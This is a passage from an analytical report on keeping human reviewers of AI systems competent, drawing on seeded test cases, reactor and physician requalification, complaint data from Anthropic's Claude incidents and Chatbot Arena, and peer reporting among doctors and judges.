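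Slow work is harder to test this way. If a lawyer needs an hour to check a contract, 69 seeded contracts would take 69 hours. A firm could give ten lawyers seven contracts each and find out whether the group had declined, but it would learn very little about any one lawyer.

### Requalification of reactor operators and pilots

Seeded cases can't easily test an emergency stop, because a convincing fake emergency could lead someone to shut down a working system. Industries with rare emergencies use periodic examinations instead.

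US rules, which FindLaw reproduces, require licensed nuclear reactor operators to complete a requalification programme of at most 24 months and pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Operators also need a medical examination every two years, according to the eCFR, the US government's online version of federal regulations. Licence renewal depends on passing the written examinations and operating tests, and on health and past performance.

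Under Part 53, a separate set of reactor rules, operators must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months. The eCFR text requires the plant to remove anyone who fails or doesn't finish the examination from licensed duties, so an operator can't stay on those duties by skipping it.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) lists airline pilots among the professions that require testing or retirement because a decline in ability could kill people.

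An announced examination measures what people can do when they have prepared for it. An operator who passes may still be inattentive on an ordinary night shift, and seeded cases are better at detecting that. Questions can also leak. According to an inspection procedure from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, plants typically repeat the same training or examination activities in successive weeks for different crews. Unless the plant varies the content, a later crew could hear about it from an earlier one.

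An AI company could cheaply copy the annual operating test that reactor operators take. Once a year, each overseer would have to notice that a simulated agent was out of control, stop it and keep the work going by other means. The rules for reactors don't prove that such a test would catch many people in decline, but without one, an employer might not learn that an overseer can't stop the system until there is a real emergency.

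### Cognitive screening at Yale New Haven Hospital

Hospitals have long reviewed their medical staff periodically without testing their ability. Most US hospitals require staff to apply for reappointment every few years, according to Undark's *Screening Older Doctors* (2020). Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut added eye and cognitive tests for staff aged 70 and over, covering abilities such as memory, hand-eye coordination, and how quickly and accurately they process information.

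Between October 2016 and January 2019, 141 clinicians, most of them physicians, took the cognitive tests. Cooney and Balcezak (2020), in *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing*, reported that 18 of them (12.7%) had deficits that could impair their ability to practise. Of those 18, six retired and 12 agreed to practise only under close supervision, according to The Hospitalist. HealthLeaders reports that another 81 scored within normal limits and went back to the usual two-year cycle, while 34 were slightly below normal or weak in one or two abilities and had to return after a year.

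*Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nobody had previously raised concerns about any of the 18 with the hospital's authorities. If the tests were right, ordinary reappointment, colleagues and patients had missed all 18. That is a poor result for periodic recertification that relies on paperwork and reputation. But it comes from one hospital, and a low score on a cognitive test does not prove bad care.

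Other hospitals' results depend on whether they count impairments found or changes to a doctor's work. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* reports that Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some cognitive impairment in 14.4% of the 160 practitioners it screened in two years. The University of Virginia's health system has screened about 200 since 2011, and screening led to significant changes in a doctor's practice or privileges in only four cases, or 2%. Hartford's programme cost $50,000 to $60,000 a year, or roughly $600 to $750 per person screened.

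### The age-discrimination lawsuit

In 2020 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, sued Yale New Haven over the policy. The complaint, EEOC (2020), relies on federal laws against age and disability discrimination. Yale kept its programme, but Hartford and several other organisations paused or closed theirs, KFF Health News reports.

The case is still waiting for trial. On 23 October 2026, Judge Kari Dooley refused to decide it for either side on the written evidence and announced a conference to schedule the trial, according to Duane Morris' *Not On The Papers* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling. She left three main disputes for the trial:

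- whether the tests predict how clinicians behave at work, which the two sides' experts dispute
- whether the policy is too broad, since it covers clinicians who teach and don't see patients
- whether Yale could assess older clinicians individually, without using age as a proxy

Yale argues that its existing measures find problems only after they occur, perhaps after a patient has been harmed. The EEOC points to the hospital's good safety record. It also told the court in 2022 that Yale had admitted it lacked evidence that the policy made patients safer (Bloomberg Law, *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says*, 2022).

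The experts also disagree about how common impairment is. Yale's expert cited an estimate of up to 28% among physicians aged 70 and over, while the EEOC's expert said the rate at age 70 was probably below 5%. These figures describe different groups. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* notes that the risk of Alzheimer's disease doubles every five years after 65, so the rate could be low at 70 and much higher among everyone over 70.

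How much a failed test should be trusted depends heavily on the rate of impairment. Suppose a test flags 80% of impaired clinicians and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 clinicians, if 28% are impaired, it correctly flags 224 and wrongly flags 72. If 5% are impaired, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so most of those who fail are sound. Confirmatory testing, which late-career programmes typically include, matters much more at the lower rate.

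Employers of AI overseers may be able to avoid this dispute by seeding fake actions into every reviewer's queue, whatever the reviewer's age. This measures the work itself, so the employer doesn't need to use age as a substitute. A hospital can't easily do the same by adding fake patients to a surgeon's list. Cognitive screening would still be useful when a reviewer's score has fallen and the employer needs to know whether illness is the cause.

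### With the AI's help or without it?

Many reviewers work with help from another AI system, which might mark suspicious actions or summarise a long document. Testing them with that help measures how well the person and the tool perform together, so a separate test without it is needed to measure what the person can still do alone. The colonoscopy studies reported detection rates with and without AI help because a better tool can raise the aided score while the person's own skill declines.

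An aided score can also hide the part of the job that only the person can do. Suppose an AI screener marks 90% of dangerous actions, and the reviewer blocks 95% of the marked ones and 30% of the unmarked ones:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 30% = 88.5%

If the reviewer grows complacent and blocks only 10% of the unmarked cases, the total block rate falls two points, to 86.5%. By the formula above, confirming that drop would take about 1,650 seeded cases. But the employer controls the seeded cases and can withhold the screener's mark from some of them. If it measures the reviewer only on those, it needs about 26 to distinguish a 30% block rate from a 10% one.

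| Oversight task | Score that matters most | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's actions | With the usual help | Seeded actions, some with the screener's mark withheld |
| Reviewing outputs | With the usual help | Seeded errors, some of which the AI checker has passed |
| Judging warnings from monitors | With the usual help | Real and false warnings, some with a wrong recommendation attached |
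| Stopping the system and continuing the work | Without help | An announced exercise with the AI off |

Unaided scores also matter for the first three tasks if the employer expects people to keep working when the tool fails. A hospital has to keep treating patients during an outage, so it has more reason to test people without the tool than a company that would pause the work.

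## What do complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

Complaints come from ordinary use, so they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, which seeded cases and examinations cannot. Anthropic saw this twice in nine months, first when server faults affected several Claude models, and then when changes to the harness made Claude Code worse. Both times, users complained for weeks before the company found the causes.

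### Faults on Anthropic's servers in 2025

This timeline combines the postmortem from Anthropic with the incident log on its status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests start going to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users begin to report worse replies |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults begin: stray foreign characters, and the compiler bug |
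| Late August | Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic rolls back the change behind the stray characters |
| 4 September | It fixes the routing and rolls back the compiler-related change on Haiku 3.5 |
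| 9 September | Its status page describes two resolved faults and thanks users for detailed reports |
| 12 September | It rolls back the compiler-related change on Opus 3 |
| 17 September | It publishes the postmortem |
| 18 September | The routing fix reaches the last platform |

Simple arithmetic shows why the early complaints did not stand out. Suppose users press "thumbs down" on 2% of normal replies and 6% of replies from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, the overall rate is

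0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 6% ≈ 2.03%

Even in the worst hour, the rate would be only 2.64%. A large service collects enough votes to measure a rise of 0.03 percentage points, but a change in what people ask about could easily move the rate by more than that.

The reports also seemed to contradict one another. Once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people got several bad replies in a row while others saw nothing wrong. Each fault had its own symptoms, which appeared at different rates on different platforms.

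Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty server could still produce a passing answer. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to examine the bad ones. Even when engineers had an example, the compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

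Complaints also helped engineers see how far a fault had spread. After rolling back the compiler-related change on Haiku 3.5, they noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and rolled the change back on that model too.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and added a test for unexpected characters. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy.

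### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic traced the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in the harness. The model's weights and the API were unaffected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium |
| Early March | It begins to investigate complaints |
| 26 March | A bug starts deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions |
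| 7 April | Anthropic raises the default effort again |
| 10 April | It fixes the deletion bug |
| 16 April | It adds a length limit to Claude's standing instructions |
| 20 April | It removes the limit |
| 23 April | It publishes its explanation and resets all subscribers' usage limits |

Complaints are a good way to find out that a company has misjudged what its users want. In the first of the three problems behind the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster, and the company decided the trade was worth making. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) therefore isn't quite right when it states that Anthropic's evaluations failed to catch any of the three. Users disagreed with the trade, and a more sensitive test would not have prevented the mistake, because the company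 was wrong about what they wanted.

The second problem was a bug. The harness normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made its earlier choices. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic believes this led to a seemingly unrelated complaint from other users, that they were reaching their usage limits too soon.

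The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit in Claude's instructions was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

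Anthropic says it was ultimately able to identify and fix the problems because users sent feedback from inside Claude Code or posted specific, reproducible examples online. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the same build as the public, that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the instructions, and that it will gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. It is also improving its automated code reviewer.

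The measures it promised in 2025 may not have helped much here. If its continuous evaluations called the model through the API, the results would have looked normal, because the faults were in the harness.

### Users' criticism and one user's logs

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's early response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reported that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, told LeadDev that the postmortem appeared roughly seven weeks after the first change.

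Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked transparency. It had announced the lower effort setting inside the product, and it published a detailed postmortem once the fixes were out. But Techzine reported that in mid-April Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, was still attributing the recent changes mainly to product choices. The complaints were based on real problems, as Willison (2026) concluded after the postmortem.

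Users can correctly notice that a product has got worse but misidentify the reason. Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power, which the company denies, and nothing published settles the matter. The most detailed complaint also shows how hard it is for outsiders to find the cause. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) used Claude to analyse the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

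| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These large changes fit the complaint that Claude had begun to edit code without first studying it. InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the three causes Anthropic found. The dates match less well, because most of the fall in reading came before 4 March, when the first of those causes took effect.

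Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the new model may have worked differently. The user also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to running five or ten or more across ten projects in March. Most of the January logs were lost, which leaves a baseline of only two weeks.

The analysis also reports that a script that catches phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then. But the user had chosen the phrases from incidents during the bad period, so a low count for the earlier period was likely. The logs are good evidence that Claude's behaviour changed on this user's projects, but much weaker evidence of what caused the change.

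### When the judges become stricter

Complaints can also increase when a system hasn't changed, because people have come to expect more. Researchers can measure this using Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

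They assume that a visitor sees some quality in each answer, qₐ and q_b, and has a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The visitor votes "both are bad" when

max(qₐ, q_b) < r

If the threshold rises, more pairs of answers fail to reach it. Choosing the better answer in a pair only requires comparing the two, so a change in the threshold should affect the ranking much less.

To measure the trend, the researchers fitted a model of the form

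share of "both are bad" votes = αₚ + β × months since May 2023

where αₚ is a separate starting level for each pair of models and β is the monthly rise they have in common. The estimate of β was 1.71 percentage points, compared with an average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

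The ranking stayed steady. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of all votes. It had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and few models.

The researchers tested other explanations for the rise. Harder questions may explain part of it, but it was still 1.30 points a month among easy English prompts. If suppliers had secretly altered their fixed versions, models with published weights should have been less affected, but their rise was larger, at 2.12 points a month. The rise also appeared when the researchers compared each voter with themselves over time (1.90 points a month). Voters who joined later were stricter from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month.

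This evidence is not conclusive. The data identify voters by network address, which several people can share. They also contain no text, so nobody can check whether voters came to judge the same answer to the same question more harshly. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws instead of raising their standards. But the trend was positive in all 28 versions of the main analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and rising standards explain the overall pattern better than 106 models all getting worse.

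This creates a problem for anyone who uses complaints as an alarm. Suppose an operator investigates when the share of bad verdicts rises five points above its level at approval. With a drift of 1.71 points a month, an unchanged system would set off the alarm after

5 / 1.71 ≈ 2.9 months

The lowest estimate gives about five months and the highest about two. Drift may be slower among, say, hospital staff than among people who compare chatbots for fun. The data also end in August 2024. The operator could avoid the false alarm by resetting the baseline every month, but would then miss a real decline that was equally gradual.

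### Frozen references

A better remedy is to have people judge an unchanged reference model during the same period and subtract its drift:

adjusted change = (change in bad verdicts on the product) − (change in bad verdicts on the reference)

If bad verdicts rise from 12% to 20% for the product and from 15% to 20% for the reference, the adjusted change is 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tested this adjustment on 18 frozen models. For each model, they estimated the drift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the adjustment, 17 of the 18 models would have appeared to get worse.

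The subtraction requires more votes because chance affects all four percentages. If each percentage is based on 1,000 votes, the standard error of the adjusted change is about 2.4 points, so a three-point rise could easily be noise. With 5,000 votes each, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and a three-point rise would be strong evidence of a real change.

The reference must also be unaffected by any fault the operator is trying to find. If it runs on the same servers as the product, a server fault could make both worse, and the subtraction would hide a real decline. Saved answers avoid this, since a server fault can't alter text that the reference model wrote last year. But the operator needs to check them for facts that have since changed, or they will seem worse for a reason unrelated to people's standards.

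An operator should keep the raw figure as well. The adjusted figure helps show whether the product is worse than at approval. The raw figure may show that the product no longer meets people's needs, even if it is as good as before.

### A poll about Gemini

*Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reports a poll in which the website Android Authority asked readers whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of the more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were "yes", just under 20% were "no" and 14.6% were "not sure". The other 5.6% came from people who don't use Gemini.

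The random error for a sample this size is only about three percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for who chose to vote. The site had already published an article about Reddit users who called Gemini "dumber", and people who agreed had more reason to take part. There was no matching poll about another assistant, or from six months earlier, so we can't tell whether 60% is unusual. If standards are rising for all assistants, a similar share might say the same of one that hadn't changed.

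The question also doesn't distinguish between parts of the system. "Gemini" is the name of both a family of models and an assistant that Google has built into many products. Voters could have been using different models, plans or phones, and the poll recorded no dates, versions or examples. One commenter last thought Gemini was good and competitive in December 2025, but then compared today's Gemini with Claude, which could have improved without Gemini getting worse. Another estimated that replies had become about five times less comprehensive, which Google could check against its logs but readers cannot. The poll gives Google a reason to run a paired test, but it can't establish whether Gemini declined, when it did, or which part was responsible.

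### Complaints about doctors

Most of the evidence on complaints about people comes from medicine. *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 complaints about 11,148 doctors, collected from the public bodies that handle patients' complaints in Australia. Over a decade, 3% of practising doctors drew 49% of the complaints, and 1% drew a quarter.

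Chance alone would produce some clustering. The study's figures imply roughly 0.4 complaints per doctor over the decade. If those complaints had been distributed at random, the 3% of doctors with the most complaints would have received about 17% of the total. Their actual share was nearly three times that, so something about the doctors or their work must affect how many complaints they receive.

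Past complaints also predicted future ones. A doctor with three complaints had a 38% chance of another within a year, a doctor with five had a 59% chance, and a doctor with ten or more had a 97% chance. A regulator with limited time could sensibly start with the doctors who have the most complaints.

A long list of complaints doesn't show that a doctor has declined, since the doctor may have drawn them at the same rate for 20 years. The risk also varies with the type of work, and plastic surgeons had twice the risk of a further complaint that general practitioners had. The public bodies generally don't rule on whether a complaint is justified. Some complaints, 15% of the total, concerned a doctor's attitude or manner.

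The link between age and complaints is only weak evidence of decline. Bismark and colleagues found that doctors over 35 had a 30% to 40% higher risk of a further complaint than younger ones, with little difference between middle-aged and older doctors. A later Australian study of many health professions, *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, found that, compared with practitioners aged 26 to 35, the risk was 1.5 times as high at ages 36 to 45 and 2.1 times as high at 66 to 75. The later rise could reflect failing ability, but few people have declined with age by 40, so something else must explain the earlier rise.

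Comparing each doctor with their own past would be a better test of decline, but complaints are too rare for it to work quickly. In the later study, general practitioners drew about 75 complaints per 1,000 years of practice, or about one per doctor every 13 years. Even if a doctor's decline tripled that rate, the next complaint would take more than four years on average.

This problem applies to the people who oversee an AI system used by millions, but not to the system itself. The people affected by a reviewer's mistake usually don't know that there was a reviewer. An employer that recorded who handled each case could count complaints by reviewer, and might find them clustered on a few people, as in Australia. It would have to allow for the number and difficulty of the cases each person reviews before drawing conclusions.

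### People who don't complain

Most people who think something has gone wrong never make a formal complaint. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* reports on 1,116 people from a population survey in Tromsø, Norway, who believed they had experienced such an event. About 41% had considered complaining and 28% had complained orally, but only 11% had complained in writing. *Customer Healthcare Complaints in Brazil Are Seldom about Medical Errors* cites an Israeli study by Gal and Doron in which fewer than 10% filed a complaint.

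People who complain may differ from those who don't. *Patient and public involvement in medical performance processes*, a systematic review, cites research from Australia and New Zealand in which elderly patients, poorer patients and patients of Pacific ethnicity were less likely to complain. The Tromsø survey, however, found no clear difference by age. In *Complaints handling in hospitals*, 43% of 279 people who had complained about hospitals had a higher professional or university education, a share the study describes as relatively high.

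Some people don't know where to complain or are afraid to. Most of the tuberculosis patients interviewed for *Rights and Responsibilities of Tuberculosis Patients, and the Global Fund* did not know whom to approach. One had complained about doctors' behaviour and said the doctors then filed a complaint against him.

If an AI system gets worse mainly for people who rarely complain, the number of complaints may hardly change. An operator can partly correct for this by asking users directly. In a survey cited in *Patient safety in primary care*, 29% of 2,582 patients reported negative effects of hospital care. A company could likewise ask a random sample of users about a recent answer instead of waiting for complaints.

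### Errors that nobody notices

Asking doesn't help when the person affected can't recognise the error. A patient under anaesthetic can't watch the anaesthetist work, which may be one reason Australian anaesthetists had a 35% lower risk of a further complaint than general practitioners. The German tenant who sends a signed letter because an AI system said an email was invalid may never learn that the email would have been enough.

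In software, the people who rely most on an AI system may be the least able to judge it. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs a cybersecurity firm, warned that novice developers would not catch the flaws in Claude's code. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user making a similar point about automated work, where no one is watching and a drop in quality may not show up until three tasks later.

The losses multiply. Suppose 30% of the people affected by an error notice it, and 11% of those complain in writing, as in Tromsø:

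0.30 × 0.11 ≈ 3.3%

A system that makes 10,000 errors a day would still draw about 330 complaints a day, which is plenty to analyze, while a human reviewer who misses 20 errors a year would draw fewer than one complaint a year.

Complaints about overseers are also likely to be one-sided. A developer notices at once when a reviewer blocks a harmless command, and may well complain. If the reviewer approves a dangerous command, the developer is satisfied until something breaks. A reviewer who approves everything could therefore draw fewer complaints than a careful colleague, and an employer who rewarded low complaint counts would encourage complacency. Seeded cases measure the dangerous approvals that complaints miss.

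### What a useful complaint channel needs

A complaint such as "Claude has got dumber" gives an engineer almost no useful information. A useful report includes the prompt, the reply and what was wrong with it, so that somebody else can try to reproduce the failure. That person should try several times, because faults such as the compiler bug are intermittent, and should use the same build as the user. Anthropic's staff often used a different build, and the experiments in that build hid the deletion bug.

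The software should automatically attach the time and the versions of the model and harness to each complaint, since few users know these details. It should also record the settings and which group of servers handled the request. In 2025, Anthropic knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes.

The earlier "thumbs down" example shows how much it helps to record which server produced each reply. With the usual false-alarm rate of 5% and sensitivity of 80%, detecting a rise in the overall rate from 2% to 2.03% takes about 1.2 million replies, even if nothing else changes. If the operator has the server records, it can compare the 6% rate on the wrong servers directly with the 2% rate elsewhere, which takes about 300 replies from each group. At 0.8% of traffic, the wrong servers would produce 300 replies in about 37,500 requests. As with repeated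 monthly tests, though, false alarms accumulate if the operator compares many groups.

Investigators also need the logs. On Hacker News, Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied to a user who had supplied the reference numbers of their feedback. He read all five transcripts and confirmed that every request had used high effort, so the lowered default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that would force Claude to reason every time. This fault is not among the three in Anthropic's postmortem, so that list may be incomplete.

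Logs contain private material, so the company should ask users for permission to read the conversation when they report a problem. Users also have reason to keep their own copies. The log analysis from spring 2026 was persuasive because it had dates and counts, but its largest gap was a month of logs its author had lost.

Finally, somebody outside the team that made the change should read the complaints. A team that has just released an improvement can easily believe that users are mistaken, and sometimes they are. An independent reader could compare the complaints with verdicts on a frozen reference and open an investigation without the team's agreement. The Australian complaint bodies offer a partial model, because they are separate from the clinic or hospital, charge nothing and don't require a lawyer. No study of the Claude incidents tests whether such a reader would have shortened them.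 An independent reader seems likely to have helped with the deletion bug, which produced distinctive symptoms, but less likely to have helped in the first weeks of August 2025, when under 1% of requests were affected and nobody could identify them.

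## Will peers report a colleague or a system that is failing?

Colleagues see how a person works, whereas a customer usually sees only the result and an examiner sees a prepared performance. If two people share a queue of agent actions to approve, one may notice that the other approves file changes without opening them, asks the same question twice in a morning, or leaves the hard cases for somebody else. No customer would complain about this, and an annual exercise might miss it. But the colleague may say nothing, out of loyalty, fear of reprisal, doubt about their own judgement, or an assumption that someone else will deal with it.

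### Doctors who knew of a failing colleague

Medicine has figures on how often people stay silent about a failing colleague. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 survey of US physicians in seven specialties. Of 2,938 eligible physicians, 1,891 (64.4%) replied. Of those who replied, 309 (17%) had direct personal knowledge, from the past three years, of an impaired or incompetent physician in their own hospital, group or practice.

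Two-thirds of the 309 physicians had reported the most recent case to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority, but about 100 had not. Yet 64% of everyone surveyed completely agreed that doctors should report all such colleagues.

The survey also asked the 309 whether they had ever failed to report in those three years for any of seven reasons.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 |
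|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be excessively punished | 9% |
| They did not know how to report | 8% |
| It could easily happen to them | 8% |

The last two figures come from American Medical News (2010), which wrongly describes all seven as shares of the doctors who did not report. The true shares among those doctors must be higher. If none of the 58 physicians who gave the most common reason had reported their latest case, they would make up more than half of the doctors who did not report.

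When each witness expects another to report a colleague's decline, extra witnesses give everyone a better excuse not to. More witnesses would make a report more likely if they decided independently. For example, if three colleagues each had a two-thirds chance of reporting a doctor's decline, the chance that nobody did would be (1/3)³, or about 4%. An employer could make people less likely to leave reporting to others by regularly asking everyone who works with a reviewer whether they have concerns, so that nobody has to volunteer an accusation.

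Among doctors who knew of a failing colleague, 76% of those in hospitals and clinics reported it, compared with 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that isolated doctors may not know the reporting procedure, or may depend on colleagues for referrals and fear losing them. Graduates of foreign medical schools also reported less often than US graduates (45% against 73%), perhaps because they felt more vulnerable to retaliation. Reviewers of AI outputs who work on short contracts could feel vulnerable too.

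Anaesthetists were the most likely to know of a failing colleague (26%) and paediatricians the least (9%). One plausible reason is that anaesthetists work in the same room as surgeons. Since their patients are unconscious, colleagues may be the only people who see a mistake.

Nobody checked whether the colleagues described in the survey were impaired or incompetent, and some respondents may have mistaken a disagreement about treatment for incompetence. Others may not have admitted that they failed to report a colleague, so the researchers think the true share who failed to report was probably higher. The survey also counts only problems that somebody noticed. At Yale New Haven, nobody had raised concerns about any of the 18 clinicians whose tests showed deficits, either because colleagues saw nothing or because they kept quiet.

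DesRoches and colleagues recommend protecting the identity of anyone who reports a colleague, telling them in confidence what came of the report, and giving outside bodies a larger role. Relying on colleagues alone is risky, although hospitals have other checks. Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues* describes an editorial by Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association, who noted that co-workers are generally considered the first line of defence.

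Doctors' reasons for staying silent about colleagues probably apply to AI oversight too, because they come from working with other people rather than from practicing medicine. Many US states legally require doctors to report impaired colleagues, but someone who reviews an AI agent's actions may have no such duty, and may have nobody to tell except their own manager.

An employer could send some actions to two reviewers and compare their decisions, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But if a second reviewer checks 20 of the 400 actions a day, and one in 2,000 is dangerous, both reviewers will see the same dangerous action only once every 100 working days on average. The employer can measure missed dangers much faster with seeded cases. Colleagues are more useful for noticing habits that explain why somebody's score has fallen, such as approving a change without reading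 it.

### The case of Judge Pauline Newman

Raising concerns about a colleague can start a dispute that lasts for years. Pauline Newman, now 99, has served since 1984 on the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals including those on patents, trade and veterans' benefits. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines to take up suspended 98-year-old judge's bid to hear*, judges and staff expressed concern that she could not keep up with her workload. The chief judge, Kimberly Moore, told Newman that she could retire or take senior status, a form of semi-retirement with fewer cases.

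Newman refused both. In March 2023 Moore opened a formal complaint, citing Newman's health problems in 2021 and a fainting episode in 2022. Moore found probable cause to believe that Newman's health had left her unable to serve as an active judge, and that her habitual delays were harming the court's work.

Moore and two other judges on the court then investigated. The Federal Circuit's *Report and Recommendation of the Special Committee* (2023) cites Newman's interactions with staff, her delays in deciding cases and an expert consultant's advice as reasons for medical tests. People close to a judge may not want to help with an inquiry like this. In a deposition attached to the report, one of Newman's clerks repeatedly invoked the right against self-incrimination when the judges asked about her work and Newman's health. She continued after Moore warned that refusing to cooperate could lead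 to a misconduct charge. The clerk was following a lawyer's advice, so her silence doesn't show whether she had anything to report.

The committee ordered neurological and neuropsychological tests by professionals it would choose, and asked for medical records and an interview. Newman refused, arguing that the demands were unlawful. Her lawyers said that a neurologist she chose, Ted Rothstein, had found no significant cognitive deficits, and the committee complained in the Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* that they had not attached his report. According to the Federal Circuit's *Report & Recommendation of the Special Committee* (2025), Rothstein had himself recommended neuropsychological testing. But he considered Newman fit to serve and forcefully rejected the committee's conclusions, as Bloomberg Government's *Doctor Who Examined 96-Year-Old Judge Slams Suspension, Report*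 (2023) describes.

A neurosurgeon who examined Newman in 2024 also found her able to do her job. The committee hired three medical experts to review his report, and they disagreed with his conclusion that she showed no signs of cognitive impairment. Newman's lawyers had a chance to question them under oath.

The Federal Circuit's *In re Complaint No. 23-90015* (2025) explains that after Newman refused the tests, the committee focused on whether the refusal was itself misconduct. The court's judicial council, made up of its active judges, suspended her from hearing cases for a year in September 2023 and renewed the suspension in 2024 and 2025. In the Judicial Conference's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), a national committee of judges upheld the latest renewal but expressed no view on whether she could do her job.

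Newman's lawyers accuse her colleagues of trying to silence a judge who has written more than 300 dissents. They also argue that repeated suspensions amount to removal from office, which the Constitution allows only through impeachment. The investigating committee responds that people whose cases come before the court need to know its judges are not impaired, and that a judge should not be able to block an inquiry by refusing to cooperate.

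The evidence so far does not show whether Newman's colleagues noticed a real decline or have kept a capable judge from hearing cases for more than three years. A decline would have been hard for outsiders to see, because someone can speak well in public and still struggle with work that only colleagues see. ABA Journal's *Federal appeals judge, 98, plans to 'continue the battle' after panel recommends continued suspension* reports that the committee did not accept her eloquence as a reason to skip the tests.

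The accusation of bias is harder to answer because the people who raised the concern also judged it. The caption of the D.C. Circuit's *Newman v. Moore* (2025) lists Moore as chief judge and as chair of both the judicial council and the investigating committee. The Chief Justice can transfer a complaint to another court. Fix the Court, an advocacy group, lists such transfers in *The 28 Times (And Counting) a Judicial Misconduct Complaint Has Been Transferred* (2024), which has since been updated to include Newman's case. Newman said in a 2024 filing that no earlier complaint against a circuit judge had stayed in the judge's own circuit after reaching a committee investigation. The Federal Circuit committee had rejected her requests for a transfer.

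In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of Judge Newman's lawsuit. It held that any remedy had to come from a judicial council or the Judicial Conference, according to Bloomberg Government's *DC Circuit Rejects Judge Newman's Appeal in Suspension Case* (2025). But the court also said she had "substantial arguments" that the suspension threatened judicial independence, as Courthouse News reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in June 2026.

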